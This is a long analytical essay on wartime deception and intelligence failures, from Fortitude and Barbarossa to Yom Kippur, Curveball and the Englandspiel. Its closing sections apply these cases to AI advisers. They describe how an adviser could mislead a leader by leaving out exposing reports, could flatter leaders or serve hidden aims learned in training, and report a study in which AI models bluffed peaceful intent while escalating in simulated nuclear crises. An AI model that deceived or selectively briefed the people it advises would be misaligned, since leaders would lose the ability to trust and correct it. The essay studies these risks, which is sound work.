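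The CIA's *Deception Maxims* uses the name Jones's lemma for the general rule that deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information and easier as the deceiver controls more of them. For example, suppose each channel outside the deceiver's control independently has a 20% chance of exposing the lie. The lie then has an 80% chance of going undetected with one such channel, 33% with five, and 11% with ten. If the deceiver takes over five of the ten, the chance rises back to 33%.

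This works only if the channels are independent. Ten newspapers that copy one news agency are a single channel, and so are several agents who all report to MI5. In 1944 the Germans received agent reports, radio intercepts and photographs that agreed with one another because the Allies had arranged it.

### When to spend a trusted agent

A double agent who tells one enormous lie may never be believed again, so the deceiver has to choose when to use the lie. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) illustrates this choice with a die, where each roll represents the stakes of the latest event. The published figures fit a game with these rules. A player who uses the deception wins twice the roll in dollars, and the game ends. A player who waits pays the amount rolled and rolls again.

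| Lowest roll on which the player uses the asset | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 |
| 2 | $7.80 |
| 3 | $8.25 |
| 4 | $8.00 |
| 5 | $6.00 |
| 6 | −$3.00 |

The best policy is to wait for a three or more. The player then wins $9 on average and has paid 75 cents on average while waiting. Holding out for a six wins $12, but the average cost of waiting is $15.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapts the model to secret flaws in an enemy's computers, which it compares to double agents. Stealth is the chance that the asset survives if its owner uses it, and persistence is the chance that it survives if its owner leaves it alone. In the paper's example, using an asset halves its chance of surviving the year, and a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now. If persistence is only 10%, the owner should use the asset at once, whatever the stakes. If persistence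 is 100%, the owner should wait until the stakes are four or more. Waiting is even more worthwhile when a few rare events matter far more than all the others.

Britain's double agents in 1944 fit the argument for saving a means of deception until the stakes are high. A big lie would probably expose them, and no later event was likely to matter as much as the Normandy invasion. MI5 had also kept them running for years, though a single defector from the Abwehr could have ruined the system. The Germans trusted the agent Garbo even more after the lie, but his controllers could not have counted on that.

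The model supports the Army manual's warning that an opponent may save its best deception for the highest stakes. Axelrod adds that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent at those moments. Garbo's good record up to June 1944 was poor evidence that he would be truthful about the invasion. Axelrod also suggests that better observation technology could increase the potential for deception, which seems to contradict Jones. Both can be right, because a new sensor makes deception harder as long as the enemy cannot influence what it records, but fooling a sensor becomes very valuable once it has been reliable for years.

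### Why a rational enemy might believe a lie

Neither of these ideas explains why the Germans should have paid attention to a fake army when they knew the Allies wanted to mislead them. The economist Vincent Crawford addressed this question in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), using Fortitude as the main example. He also asked why the Allies pretended to threaten Calais and attacked Normandy rather than the reverse, which would have gained them more if it had worked.

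In the model, the Allies choose where to attack and the Germans choose where to defend. The Allies gain nothing by attacking a defended place, and the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. Crawford assumes only that an undefended Calais is worth more to the Allies than an undefended Normandy. The table uses example values of 2 for Calais and 1 for Normandy.

| Allied gain | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
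|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 0 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | 0 |

Without any messages, each side has to be unpredictable. The Germans defend Calais two-thirds of the time, the Allies attack Normandy two-thirds of the time, and the Allies gain 2/3 on average. Suppose the Allies can first send a message about their plans at almost no cost, such as a fake army in the Thames estuary. If both sides are fully rational, and each knows that the other is, the message changes nothing, because the Germans know the Allies would send whatever message helped them most and so ignore it.

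Crawford then allows for simpler commanders on both sides. Some Allied commanders always tell the truth and some always lie, while some German commanders always believe the message and some always assume the opposite. If simple commanders are common enough, the result changes even when a calculating Allied commander faces a calculating German one. The German cannot tell whether the message comes from an honest opponent or a calculating one, and Calais is the worse place to lose. With the values in the table, the German does best to defend Calais whenever the chance of an attack there is above one third. A calculating Allied commander can work this out, so he attacks Normandy and gains 1 instead of 2/3. If believers outnumber the Germans who assume the opposite, he also pretends to threaten Calais.

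So the Allies only had to keep the Germans believing that an attack on Calais was likely enough to make leaving it undefended reckless, even if they weren't certain it would come. This is roughly what the Allies achieved. However, Crawford's model has only one message and one battle, so it leaves out the years MI5 spent on Garbo's reputation.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that easy forgery will favour deceivers for long. A message that is easy to fake works only on a target who thinks it might be honest. Once every government knows that anyone can produce a convincing recording, none should put much trust in a recording without other evidence to support it.

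### What AI does not make cheaper

Godson and Wirtz list four things that a deception campaign needs: a coherent plan, an understanding of how the target sees the world, channels that reach it, and feedback. The content of the messages hardly features in the list. The Germans believed Pujol's letters because they thought they had recruited him. A language model could now match the volume of Pujol and Harris's writing in a day or so and keep the stories of 27 invented people consistent, which would have saved MI5 a great deal of work. But the Germans would not have had the same reason to believe better letters from a stranger.

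Secrecy required state powers, such as those Britain used in April 1944 to bar visitors from a strip of its coast and stop most foreign embassies from sending coded messages home. The false story also had to match evidence beyond the deceivers' own reports. An AI system can write a thousand consistent reports of an army in Kent, but a commercial satellite will still photograph empty fields unless somebody fills them with decoys. Villalobos and Savitz, two RAND researchers writing for the Modern War Institute, accept that an attacker can exploit modern sensors by feeding them false information. They still think deception depends most on skilled people with detailed intelligence about the enemy, and on planners who can coordinate several commands.

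Feedback may be the scarcest of the four. AI can translate and sort intercepted messages, but somebody has to intercept and decrypt them first. A forger who posts a false video can count its views, but that count won't reveal whether any general believed the video.

AI does help deceivers reach their targets in one respect. Godson and Wirtz expected television news and the internet to give foreign deceivers new ways to reach American officials, and thought that information is often more convincing when the target seems to come across it by accident. But most of these channels are open to everyone, and recent forgeries have mostly circulated in public, where anyone with better information can contradict them.

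This reasoning is much stronger for a deception that has to last weeks than for one that has to last ten minutes. Fortitude South had to stay believable despite daily contact with the real Allied army. A cloned voice on the telephone during a missile alert would need to control only one channel for one call, and might do its harm before anyone checked it against other evidence. Jones gave the telephone hoax as his example of an easy deception. The forger would still have to reach the right person and predict their reaction, and would get no second attempt if the call went wrong.

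### Do uncontrolled channels matter?

Heuer thought that deceivers worry too much about leaks and about channels they don't control, because a target explains away most evidence against what it already believes. Whaley's finding that every strategic victim had some warning supports this. Daniel and colleagues were also struck that deceivers nearly always gain an advantage despite the many things they cannot control.

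Fortitude itself provides evidence for Heuer. Zaloga writes that the German naval command in the west doubted the agents who reported shipping in south-east England, and correctly placed most of the shipping around Portsmouth and to the west. German air force analysts noticed that Allied bombing of bridges over the Seine and the Loire seemed designed to cut Normandy off. Both groups had channels that Britain did not control and came close to the truth, but neither had much influence in Berlin or at Rundstedt's headquarters. In terms of Jones's lemma, the chance that such channels exposed the deception was well below 20%, because somebody in authority had to listen to the people using them.

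Defenders of the control view can answer that expecting an invasion at Calais was not enough to deceive the Germans. After 6 June the Germans faced a real invasion and could count the divisions in it. They could expect a second one only if they thought the Allies had dozens of divisions to spare, and that belief depended on the divisions the Allies had invented. Cockade failed even though it also threatened the coast near Calais, where the Germans already expected an invasion.

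Heuer seems right that a deceiver can leave some channels uncontrolled. The Allies never silenced the German navy's analysts and did not need to. But they controlled or blocked most of the evidence about how many divisions were in Britain, the fact that mattered most after D-Day.

### How much did Fortitude matter?

The most dramatic account of Garbo's influence appears in the New Republic's *Spy v. Spy*, a review of Stephan Talty's book about Pujol. It says Hitler had just agreed to send reinforcements from Calais to Normandy when Garbo's report of 9 June arrived, and that he reversed the order after studying it. According to MI5, Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, overruled Rommel's proposal to move divisions from Calais to Normandy. The US Army article notes that Rundstedt cited Garbo's reports in his accounts of meetings with Field Marshal Keitel, the head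 of the German high command.

The historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argues in *D-Day deception* (2009) that other factors contributed at least as much as the deception to the victory in Normandy, and that the Allies could have won without it. She also thinks that exaggerating Fortitude's effect has distracted historians from technical and military reasons for the German failure. The book led a reviewer at HistoryNet to start doubting the familiar story about Garbo.

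There are good reasons to be cautious about how much Garbo's report delayed German reinforcements. Allied aircraft had wrecked the railways and bridges that the reinforcements needed, and many of the infantry divisions near Calais had little transport of their own. Hitler had expected a landing there before Garbo reported one. The Germans held back an armoured division, the 1st SS Panzer, on 10 June, but it had troops fighting near Caen by the end of the month, so the deception delayed that division by a few weeks at most. An officer who cites a report in support of a decision may also have made the decision before seeing the report.

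However, Barbier's argument is mainly about who won the battle and why, and the Allies could have won without Fortitude but with heavier losses. The evidence that the Germans believed in the invented divisions is very strong, because it includes their own estimates and Hitler's remarks to the ambassador. The evidence that this belief helped keep troops near Calais is fairly strong, since the Germans would have found a second landing hard to imagine without it. It is much less certain how many Allied lives Fortitude saved, or whether it decided the campaign.

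Barbier's doubts weaken the control view's best example of what control can achieve. But Britain ran every known German spy in the country, read the enemy's ciphers and dominated the air, and historians still cannot agree on how much the deception gained. A forger with none of these advantages therefore has less reason to expect a large effect. The doubts also leave more of the explanation to Hitler and his generals, who had settled on Calais before anyone tried to persuade them.

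## The view that leaders and their staffs mostly mislead themselves

People who hold this view think most wartime deceptions depend on a belief the target already has, such as Hitler's belief that the Allies would invade at Calais. The target's own organisation filters out what contradicts the belief, and the deceiver only supplies more material to support it. They think the mistakes that matter most here are ones Heuer set aside, which come from self-interest, ideology or a person's role in an organisation.

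A leader can also be badly wrong about an enemy who isn't lying. Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* that leaders rarely try to see a dispute through the opponent's eyes and are far too confident that they know what the opponent thinks. In the 1930s some British ministers thought a sound economy would deter Hitler, while Churchill wanted a large army. Neither side tried as hard as it could have to find out what Hitler feared.

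### Stalin and the ultimatum that never came

By June 1941 Stalin had several reasons to think Germany would not attack that year. The historian Stephen Kotkin lists them in an essay reposted by Anixneuseis as *When Stalin Faced Hitler*. Germany had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts, and Britain was still undefeated. Germany was also short of supplies, and an invasion would put deliveries from the Soviet Union at risk. Stalin expected Hitler to demand territory first, and he meant to drag out the talks until it was too late in the year to invade. Even if fighting broke out, he thought the Germans would need two more weeks to bring up their main force.

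German deceivers gave Stalin innocent explanations for the troops on his border. One was a pretended invasion of Britain, which began in February as Operations Shark and Harpoon (Ziemke, *Stalin Deceived*). Kotkin told the Hoover Institution (2018) that the Germans let Soviet spies overhear two more stories, that the troops in south-eastern Europe would attack British positions in the Middle East and that they were there to frighten Stalin into handing over Ukraine without a fight. Kotkin thinks the Ukraine story was the one Stalin believed. *What Stalin Knew*, Steury's 2006 review of a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, mentions two letters to Stalin in which Hitler promised "on my honor as a head of state" not to attack, though their authenticity is open to question.

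By one count, Stalin received 87 credible warnings of the German invasion. On 16 June a source in the German Air Ministry reported that Hitler had decided to attack on the 22nd. Fitin (2015), the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, recalls in his translated memoir, *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, that Stalin summoned him and his minister and asked what kind of man the source was. They said there was no reason to doubt him. "Disinformation!" Stalin answered. "You are free to go." The two men left worried that the source might be wrong and cabled Berlin to have the report checked, but the invasion came before the reply.

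The warning therefore reached Stalin, and he did not believe it. But his doubts were less absurd than they look now. Fourteen predicted dates for the attack had already passed. Soviet military intelligence estimated that 120 to 122 German divisions faced the Soviet Union and 122 to 126 faced Britain. The actual number on the Soviet front was about 200. Anyone who trusted the estimates could reasonably think that Hitler had not yet chosen between the two countries. Churchill and Roosevelt had also sent warnings, but both stood to gain from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union.

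Fear made the mistake harder to correct. Steury describes two heads of Soviet military intelligence. Ivan Proskurov insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that did not fit Stalin's beliefs, and prospered. General Georgy Zhukov later recalled that anyone who told Stalin he was wrong might be "taken to have coffee with Beria", the head of the secret police.

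In *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*, the historian Roberts (2018) disagrees with part of this account. He points out that Stalin kept receiving reports that contradicted him, although he sometimes responded with obscene abuse. Roberts thinks Stalin made a rational gamble, believing that the Red Army could hold the frontier and that a mistake about the date would therefore do little harm.

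Fitin's experience supports Roberts on the flow of reports, since nobody kept his warning from Stalin. Fear mainly discouraged people from arguing after Stalin had rejected a report. Deference did too, because Zhukov and the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, assumed Stalin had better information than they did. They still pressed him on the evening of 21 June to put the border troops on high alert, and an order went out that night. Czak (2014), in *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*, doubts that a warning would have helped much by then even if Stalin had believed it, because the Soviet Union probably had no time left to react without Germany noticing.

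### Israel and the fourth exercise

Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to attack Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not launch a full attack without Egypt. Its officers called this theory "the conception". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry into the surprise attack of October 1973, found that the theory was obsolete by the time of the war and that intelligence officers clung to it anyway.

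Egypt disguised its build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020) cites a post-war army investigation which found that Egypt and Syria knew how much weight Israel gave to Arab fear of its army, so they also fed Israel a great deal of false information about how frightened they were.

An earlier alarm had made the cover story easier to believe. In the spring of 1973, reports suggested that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on a costly alert. Eli Zeira, the new head of military intelligence, thought there would be no war, and he was right. According to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, he later testified that Egypt had massed troops for exercises in 1971, 1972 and May 1973. He said that an officer looking at the same thing "for the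 fourth time" reads it as a drill.

This time the Egyptian and Syrian deployments were larger than any before and faced the front lines. Ashraf Marwan, a close aide to President Sadat who was spying for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned of war on 1 October. Zeira's research department received many other warnings but did not pass most of them on. No other body in the country evaluated intelligence, so the prime minister and cabinet had no second opinion to compare with the department's.

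On 3 October the head of research, Arye Shalev, told the prime minister, Golda Meir, and her advisers that war seemed unlikely. Nobody present disagreed, according to a published translation of the commission's report, *Israel* (1974). Meir put the border situation on the agenda for the cabinet meeting of 7 October, but Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

Zeira had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves. The army relied on this promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* adds that Israel had listening equipment on the Egyptian side of the canal, but Zeira refused to switch it on and let his superiors believe it was working and "totally quiet". If that is right, Israel's leaders were misled by one of their own officers and reassured by silence from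 equipment that was turned off.

Some people doubted the theory. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* shows the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, questioning Zeira's and Elazar's evaluations ten months before the war. In late September 1973 the northern commander, Yitzhak Hofi, said he was worried about the Golan Heights, and the army sent some more tanks and guns there. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) records that Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines on 5 October. The commission still recommended Elazar's removal, partly because it thought he should have asked for some of the reserves at the beginning of that week.

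### Curveball and the weapons Iraq did not have

American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq, warning of a danger that did not exist. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than Western intelligence had thought, and Iraq hid its biological programme until 1995. Analysts did not want to underestimate Saddam Hussein again. In October 2002 the agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

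Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one man, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence about laboratories on trucks that made biological weapons. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which gave him the codename Curveball and sent out nearly a hundred reports based on what he said. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam. Before the war, the Iraqi government had truthfully denied having such weapons, but its years of concealment made the denial hard to believe.

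The number of reports mattered because people tend to count them as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the laboratories exist, and that a report of them is twice as likely to arrive if they do. Five independent reports should raise the chance to 89%, but five from the same man should raise it only to 33%.

In 2005, a commission appointed by President Bush and led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraqi weapons. The Germans had not let the CIA question Curveball, and the one American official who met him before the war came away with doubts. Some CIA officers also doubted him, but Secretary of State Colin Powell still described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Another source had seemed to confirm the story. The Defense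 Intelligence Agency had already identified him as a fabricator but did not withdraw his reports, so other analysts kept using them.

The commission found no case in which political pressure had made analysts change a judgement, but it did find that they worked in a climate that discouraged scepticism about what everyone believed. After the invasion, CIA analysts who pressed for a fresh look at Curveball had to leave their office.

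### The plan Israel had already read

In 2023 Israel's army and government believed that Hamas, which governed Gaza, did not want a major war. They thought that Israeli strikes had deterred it and that it valued work permits and other economic benefits. They expected nothing worse than rockets and limited raids. Hamas encouraged this belief by staying out when Islamic Jihad, another Gaza group, fought Israel in August 2022 and May 2023.

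The strongest evidence against this belief was Hamas's plan. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained it more than a year before the attack and codenamed it Jericho Wall. The document, about 40 pages long, described an assault much like the one that followed. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised the analysis but called the scenario imaginary.

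Wirtz, in *Theory of Surprise*, builds on Michael Handel's work to offer an explanation for this kind of dismissal. Weak opponents are drawn to plans that can succeed only if the victim is unprepared. The stronger side judges such a plan by how it would fare against an alert defender, decides that it would fail, and does not prepare, which gives the plan a much better chance of success. This can happen even when the stronger side is right about a flaw in the plan. Before the Tet offensive of 1968, American analysts dismissed reports that North Vietnam meant to start a popular revolt in the South. They correctly judged that southerners would not revolt, but the offensive still took place.

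The Israeli army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had treated the plan as an aspiration beyond Hamas's ability. The night before the attack, officers noticed that dozens of Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Senior commanders discussed this and other signs, decided that an attack was not imminent, and did not put the border forces on full alert. A panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the inquiries and reported in November 2025 that several were inadequate. It treated the army's handling of the plan as a central failure. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office has said that he never saw the plan before the war. By that account, the warning stopped well below the leader, unlike Fitin's in 1941.

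### What the organisations had in common

Wirtz lists compartmentalization, groupthink and a culture of "intelligence to please" among the reasons bureaucracies are taken by surprise. The four cases shared some of these features, but not all.

| Condition | Soviet Union 1941 | Israel 1973 | United States 2002–2003 | Israel 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
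| Compartments that kept evidence apart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One source behind many reports | Partly | Disputed | Yes | No clear sign |
| Fear of contradicting the leader | Yes | Little sign | Indirect | Little sign |
| Rewards for agreement, or penalties for dissent | Yes | Little sign | Yes | Little sign |

In each case, one assessment dominated, although the American agencies recorded some disagreements. The State Department's analysts doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts thought the aluminium tubes cited as evidence were for rockets.

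Information was kept apart in different ways. Three Soviet agencies warned Stalin separately, so few people besides him could compare their reports. In Israel in 1973, senior officials did not know that the listening equipment was off. In the American case, the doubts about Curveball and the reports based on him were often in different offices. German rumours about coming demands reached Moscow through many spies and, somewhat like Curveball's hundred reports, looked like independent confirmation.

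Among these cases, fear of the leader was strong only in the Soviet Union. The Israeli analyst of 2023 put a warning in writing, and Israeli officers in 1973 had no one like Beria to fear. Removing fear would not have been enough to prevent these mistakes. A staff can agree on something false because everyone has read the same assessment and it has been right before.

In three of the cases, the belief that no attack was coming had been right before. Predicted dates for a German attack had passed without one, the alarm over Egypt in May 1973 had come to nothing, and Hamas had twice stayed out of a fight. In the Iraqi case, the agencies were correcting an earlier underestimate. Each organisation had learned a lesson from its last mistake or false alarm that was wrong for the next event.

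These conditions cannot by themselves predict a failure. In May 1973 the same Israeli department, under the same chief and using the same theory, gave the right answer. Wirtz also notes that an accurate report or analysis nearly always turns up in the files after a surprise, so finding one does not prove that the staff were unusually blind. More plausibly, the conditions make a mistaken belief last longer, which is harmful when the belief concerns an attack that is days away.

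### The case for giving the deceivers more credit

The obvious objection is that in both 1941 and 1973 an adversary was working hard to deceive the victim. Whaley argued in *Codeword Barbarossa* that a German deception campaign explains the surprise of 1941. Roberts, who otherwise defends Stalin's reasoning, also credits German deception with persuading Soviet leaders to expect an ultimatum. Even Murphy, who blames Stalin above all, refers to Stalin's "insistence on accepting German deception as truth" (quoted by HistoryNet).

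The argument about 1973 depends on whether Ashraf Marwan was deceiving Israel for Egypt. According to Egypt Today's *Israeli media says Ashraf Marwan was ‘spearhead of Egyptian deception’* (2025), a September 2025 investigation by the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth called him "the spearhead of the Egyptian deception". Ynetnews' *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy* says the investigation used previously unseen intelligence files and found that he had passed false alerts to Israel before the war. An article from ICGS goes further and claims that the theory about Egyptian air power took shape through his reports. If so, Egypt was partly responsible for what looks like Israel's self-deception.

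There are good reasons to doubt that Marwan was a double agent. *A Question of Loyalty*, a peer-reviewed article, examines the main arguments for the idea and calls them groundless. Zeira promoted it in retirement, and Brookings' *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy* sees this as an attempt to clear military intelligence of blame. On the eve of the war, Marwan told Zamir there was a 99% chance of an attack the next day, according to transcripts released by the Mossad and described in Middle East Eye's *Israel*. Unlike Garbo's warning on D-Day, this one left time to act. Meir approved full mobilisation at 9:25, more than four hours before the attack, and that is a lot of warning for Egypt to give away to protect an agent. Marwan's false alerts remain hard to explain, though Egypt may have postponed its plans, as Germany did after Sorge's early warnings.

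People who hold this view can accept that the German and Egyptian efforts were real. They would say the deceivers succeeded because they followed Magruder's principle and reinforced what the victims already believed. Iraq is their best evidence, because in that case a false belief took hold without any enemy government promoting it. Attackers can make the same kind of mistake. Hitler told the Finnish leader Carl Gustaf Mannerheim in 1942 that he had had no idea how many tanks the Soviet Union had, although Stalin had let German visitors see Soviet tank factories to deter him. Hitler added that he would have invaded anyway.

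Even so, the deceiver still matters. In 1941, Stalin's belief that Hitler would avoid a war on two fronts did not explain why millions of German soldiers were on his border, and German intelligence supplied an explanation. The Egyptian exercise served the same purpose in 1973. A preconception seems to have been necessary in both cases, and the deception probably sustained it during the last weeks, when the troop movements could no longer be hidden. Nobody knows how Stalin or Zeira would have explained those movements without the deception.

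### What follows for AI

People who hold this view worry less about an enemy's forgeries than about AI tools that confirm what a leader already thinks. A forger has to find a trusted channel and guess what the target believes, but a tool that writes a leader's briefings already has that channel, and the leader's questions and corrections reveal those beliefs. British codebreakers had to read a Japanese ambassador's telegrams to learn what Hitler thought about the invasion, whereas a leader may tell an AI adviser directly.

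Stalin's files in June 1941 contained accurate reports that war was coming and false ones that Germany was only threatening war to win concessions. If he had asked an AI system for evidence of this blackmail, it could have produced a well-sourced summary without inventing anything. Experiments on flattering chatbots are relevant to how often a system would also mention the accurate reports.

AI could recreate the other conditions too. If every agency uses the same model, several offices may reach the same wrong conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation. A system that summarises summaries could turn the claims of a single source like Curveball into many apparently separate reports, unless it tracks where each claim originated. Officers may also defer to AI as Zhukov deferred to Stalin, assuming it has more information than they do.

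The same cases suggest ways AI might help. Software lacks an intelligence officer's motives for distorting reports, such as protecting a career or fear of Beria. It could compare the reports of three rival agencies, or detect that a listening station has sent nothing because nobody switched it on. But officials decide what data a system receives and how it presents its conclusions, and an official like Golikov could change those settings as easily as he altered reports.

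People wrote the assessments in all four cases, so applying them to AI is an analogy. It is most convincing for slow crises, in which a leader asks an AI tool many questions over several weeks. The tool then has time to learn which answers the leader welcomes, which it would not have during a missile alert.

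## The view that an AI adviser could itself be the deceiver

People who hold the newest of the four views worry that an AI adviser could steer a government towards its own ends or someone else's, whereas a tool that flatters a leader makes an existing mistake worse. They argue that a target is worst off when it relies on a source that another party controls, because it acts on the false story, shows the deceiver how well the story is working and defends the source against anyone who doubts it. Britain was in that position in the occupied Netherlands for more than eighteen months, while it was running Germany's captured spies at home.

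### The England Game

In November 1941 Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), set up to arm resistance movements, parachuted a saboteur and a radio operator into the Netherlands. The Germans arrested the operator, Huub Lauwers, on 6 March 1942, and Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr asked him to keep transmitting. SOE had told its agents that they could agree to this if they left out their security check. Lauwers's check was a deliberate mistake in every sixteenth letter, and London was supposed to realise he was a prisoner if it was missing. He had sent 17 messages with the check, and on 19 March he sent one for the Germans without it.

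MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was handling SOE's radio traffic and noticed the omission. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, the head of SOE's Dutch section, Charles Blizard, blamed nerves, forgetfulness, bad equipment or atmospheric interference and kept up contact. About a week later SOE dropped another agent, and Dutch policemen working for the Germans arrested him. More agents followed, bringing radios that the Germans also took over. The Germans called the operation the Englandspiel, or England Game.

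*Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998) draws on then newly released British files to report that SOE had sent 56 agents to the Netherlands by October 1943. The Germans were waiting for 43 of them, and only eight of the 56 survived. TracesOfWar counts 95 drops, with 12 aircraft and 83 airmen lost. More than 10% of the flights ended in a loss, compared with a normal rate of 1% to 3%. Yet in May 1943 an SOE memo described a complete sabotage organisation of about 420 men in 62 cells. By then the Germans were running about 18 radio links to London. The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), a research note on captured German papers, quotes a message in which Giskes still had 11 that November.

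The security check itself worked. Early in 1942 the Germans made a captured MI6 operator transmit, and MI6 broke off contact because his check was missing. It did the same in October, when the Germans tried to use another MI6 agent's radio. SOE also received messages without the check, but found reasons to dismiss the warning.

SOE's staff had some excuse, because weak transmitters garbled many messages and a check could disappear by accident. But they investigated each omission separately and never considered them together. If interference or nerves spoiled one in five of a free operator's checks, a run of five missing checks would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 times. The staff also judged messages mainly by whether the content was plausible, and Giskes, who wrote it, had learned from captured agents what London expected to hear. Often nobody decoded the letters that held the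 check.

London went on to help the Germans improve their messages. When they transmitted as another prisoner, Han Jordaan, but left out his security check, London reminded him to use it. Giskes then got the check out of Jordaan.

The Germans also staged evidence outside the radio links. SOE ordered an attack on a radio station at Kootwijk that communicated with German submarines. In August 1942 the Germans fired blanks there for a few minutes, and the next day Dutch newspapers reported that the guards had beaten off an attack. SOE decorated the saboteur who had supposedly taken part, though he was in prison. When London called agents home to report in person, Giskes replied that they had died. In August 1943 two prisoners escaped and set off for England. Giskes radioed that they had gone over to the Germans, and the British arrested them when they arrived. According to Time's review of his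 memoir, Giskes thought SOE had made his work easier by dropping agents in the same way for over a year.

SOE's inquiry found that staff had raised serious doubts about the network by July 1942 but nobody had tested them. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later claimed that he had tried to test them. The Dutch messages contained no coding mistakes, which was odd for frightened people working in hiding, so he sent a message too garbled for an ordinary agent to read. The reply convinced him that German codebreakers were at the other end. His superior told him not to discuss it with anyone.

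Post-war inquiries found no evidence for the claim, made by some Dutch writers, that Britain knowingly sacrificed the agents. The case better supports the view that leaders mislead themselves. Hugh van der Mandele, an economist who has written about the affair, suggests that psychologists would diagnose tunnel vision, and notes that other SOE sections also missed signs that the Germans had captured their radios. Control of the radios let Giskes decide what London read. But MI6 stopped listening at once when the same Germans tried the same method on it, so the deception also depended on SOE badly wanting its Dutch network to exist.

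### Access, beliefs and feedback

Giskes reached SOE in London mainly by radio, and had to infer what it believed from its orders and from the agents he captured. Whenever SOE asked to see an agent, he had to invent an excuse. An AI adviser would need no such excuses, because nobody would expect to meet it. It would be present whenever a leader or briefer had a question, and their next question would show within seconds whether they had accepted its last answer.

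An adviser could also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing which reports to summarise. In the earlier example of Jones's lemma, a lie had an 11% chance of getting past ten independent channels. If only the tenth channel reaches the leader directly, and the adviser summarises the other nine and omits any report that exposes the lie, the chance rises to 80%.

In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) applies this worry to nuclear advice, arguing that a more capable adviser would make fewer routine mistakes but could also mislead more convincingly. A good record would not settle whether to trust it, because an honest adviser and one that would lie only in a major crisis give the same answers at other times. Even a thousand correct routine reports would not change the odds of which one it is. The double agent Garbo, for example, had a good record with German intelligence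 before he misled it about the Normandy landings in June 1944.

### Three kinds of untrustworthy adviser

An enemy could corrupt an honest AI adviser from outside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate leading AI systems. They fear that leaders unaware of these weaknesses will rely too heavily on the systems in a crisis. Lauwers's radio is the closest wartime comparison, since it belonged to SOE until the Germans took it over. An enemy that corrupts an AI system may still lack feedback unless it can also see what the leader asks.

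An AI adviser could instead secretly serve someone other than the leader from the day it was built. George Ridderhof, an Abwehr informer, won the trust of Lauwers's group by posing as a keen member of the resistance, and offered a truck to collect its first weapons. An AI system might secretly serve its supplier, a foreign intelligence service with someone on the supplier's staff, or an official in the leader's own government. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that whoever builds persuasive AI could tilt a dispute by deciding which positions it will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to it.

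Training might also unintentionally give a system aims that its users do not share. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A model can copy deception from the text it learns from. Its training may reward the wrong thing, such as answers that impress a grader rather than accurate ones. Or it may learn a goal that produced good behaviour in training but leads to different behaviour in a new situation. The nearest human comparison is Curveball, who lied about Iraq's weapons for his own reasons and had not been sent by any government.

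Chen and colleagues define deception in a way that avoids the question of whether a machine can intend anything. An output is deceptive if it gives the listener a belief that differs from the system's own, the listener acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. They exclude honest errors because the system gains nothing from them. The definition is hard to apply because it requires establishing what a system believes and what counts as a benefit to it. It could also cover a tool that flatters a leader because training rewarded it for winning approval, though it would be hard to say how much of that deception came from the tool and how much from the leader.

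### Bluffing in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models in a game assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own.

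Payne reports that AI models playing crisis games signalled peaceful intentions while preparing aggressive actions. The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time for Gemini. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, which built trust. Once a crisis had turned nuclear, most of its actions went further than it had announced. In one game, a model announced nuclear posturing but threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

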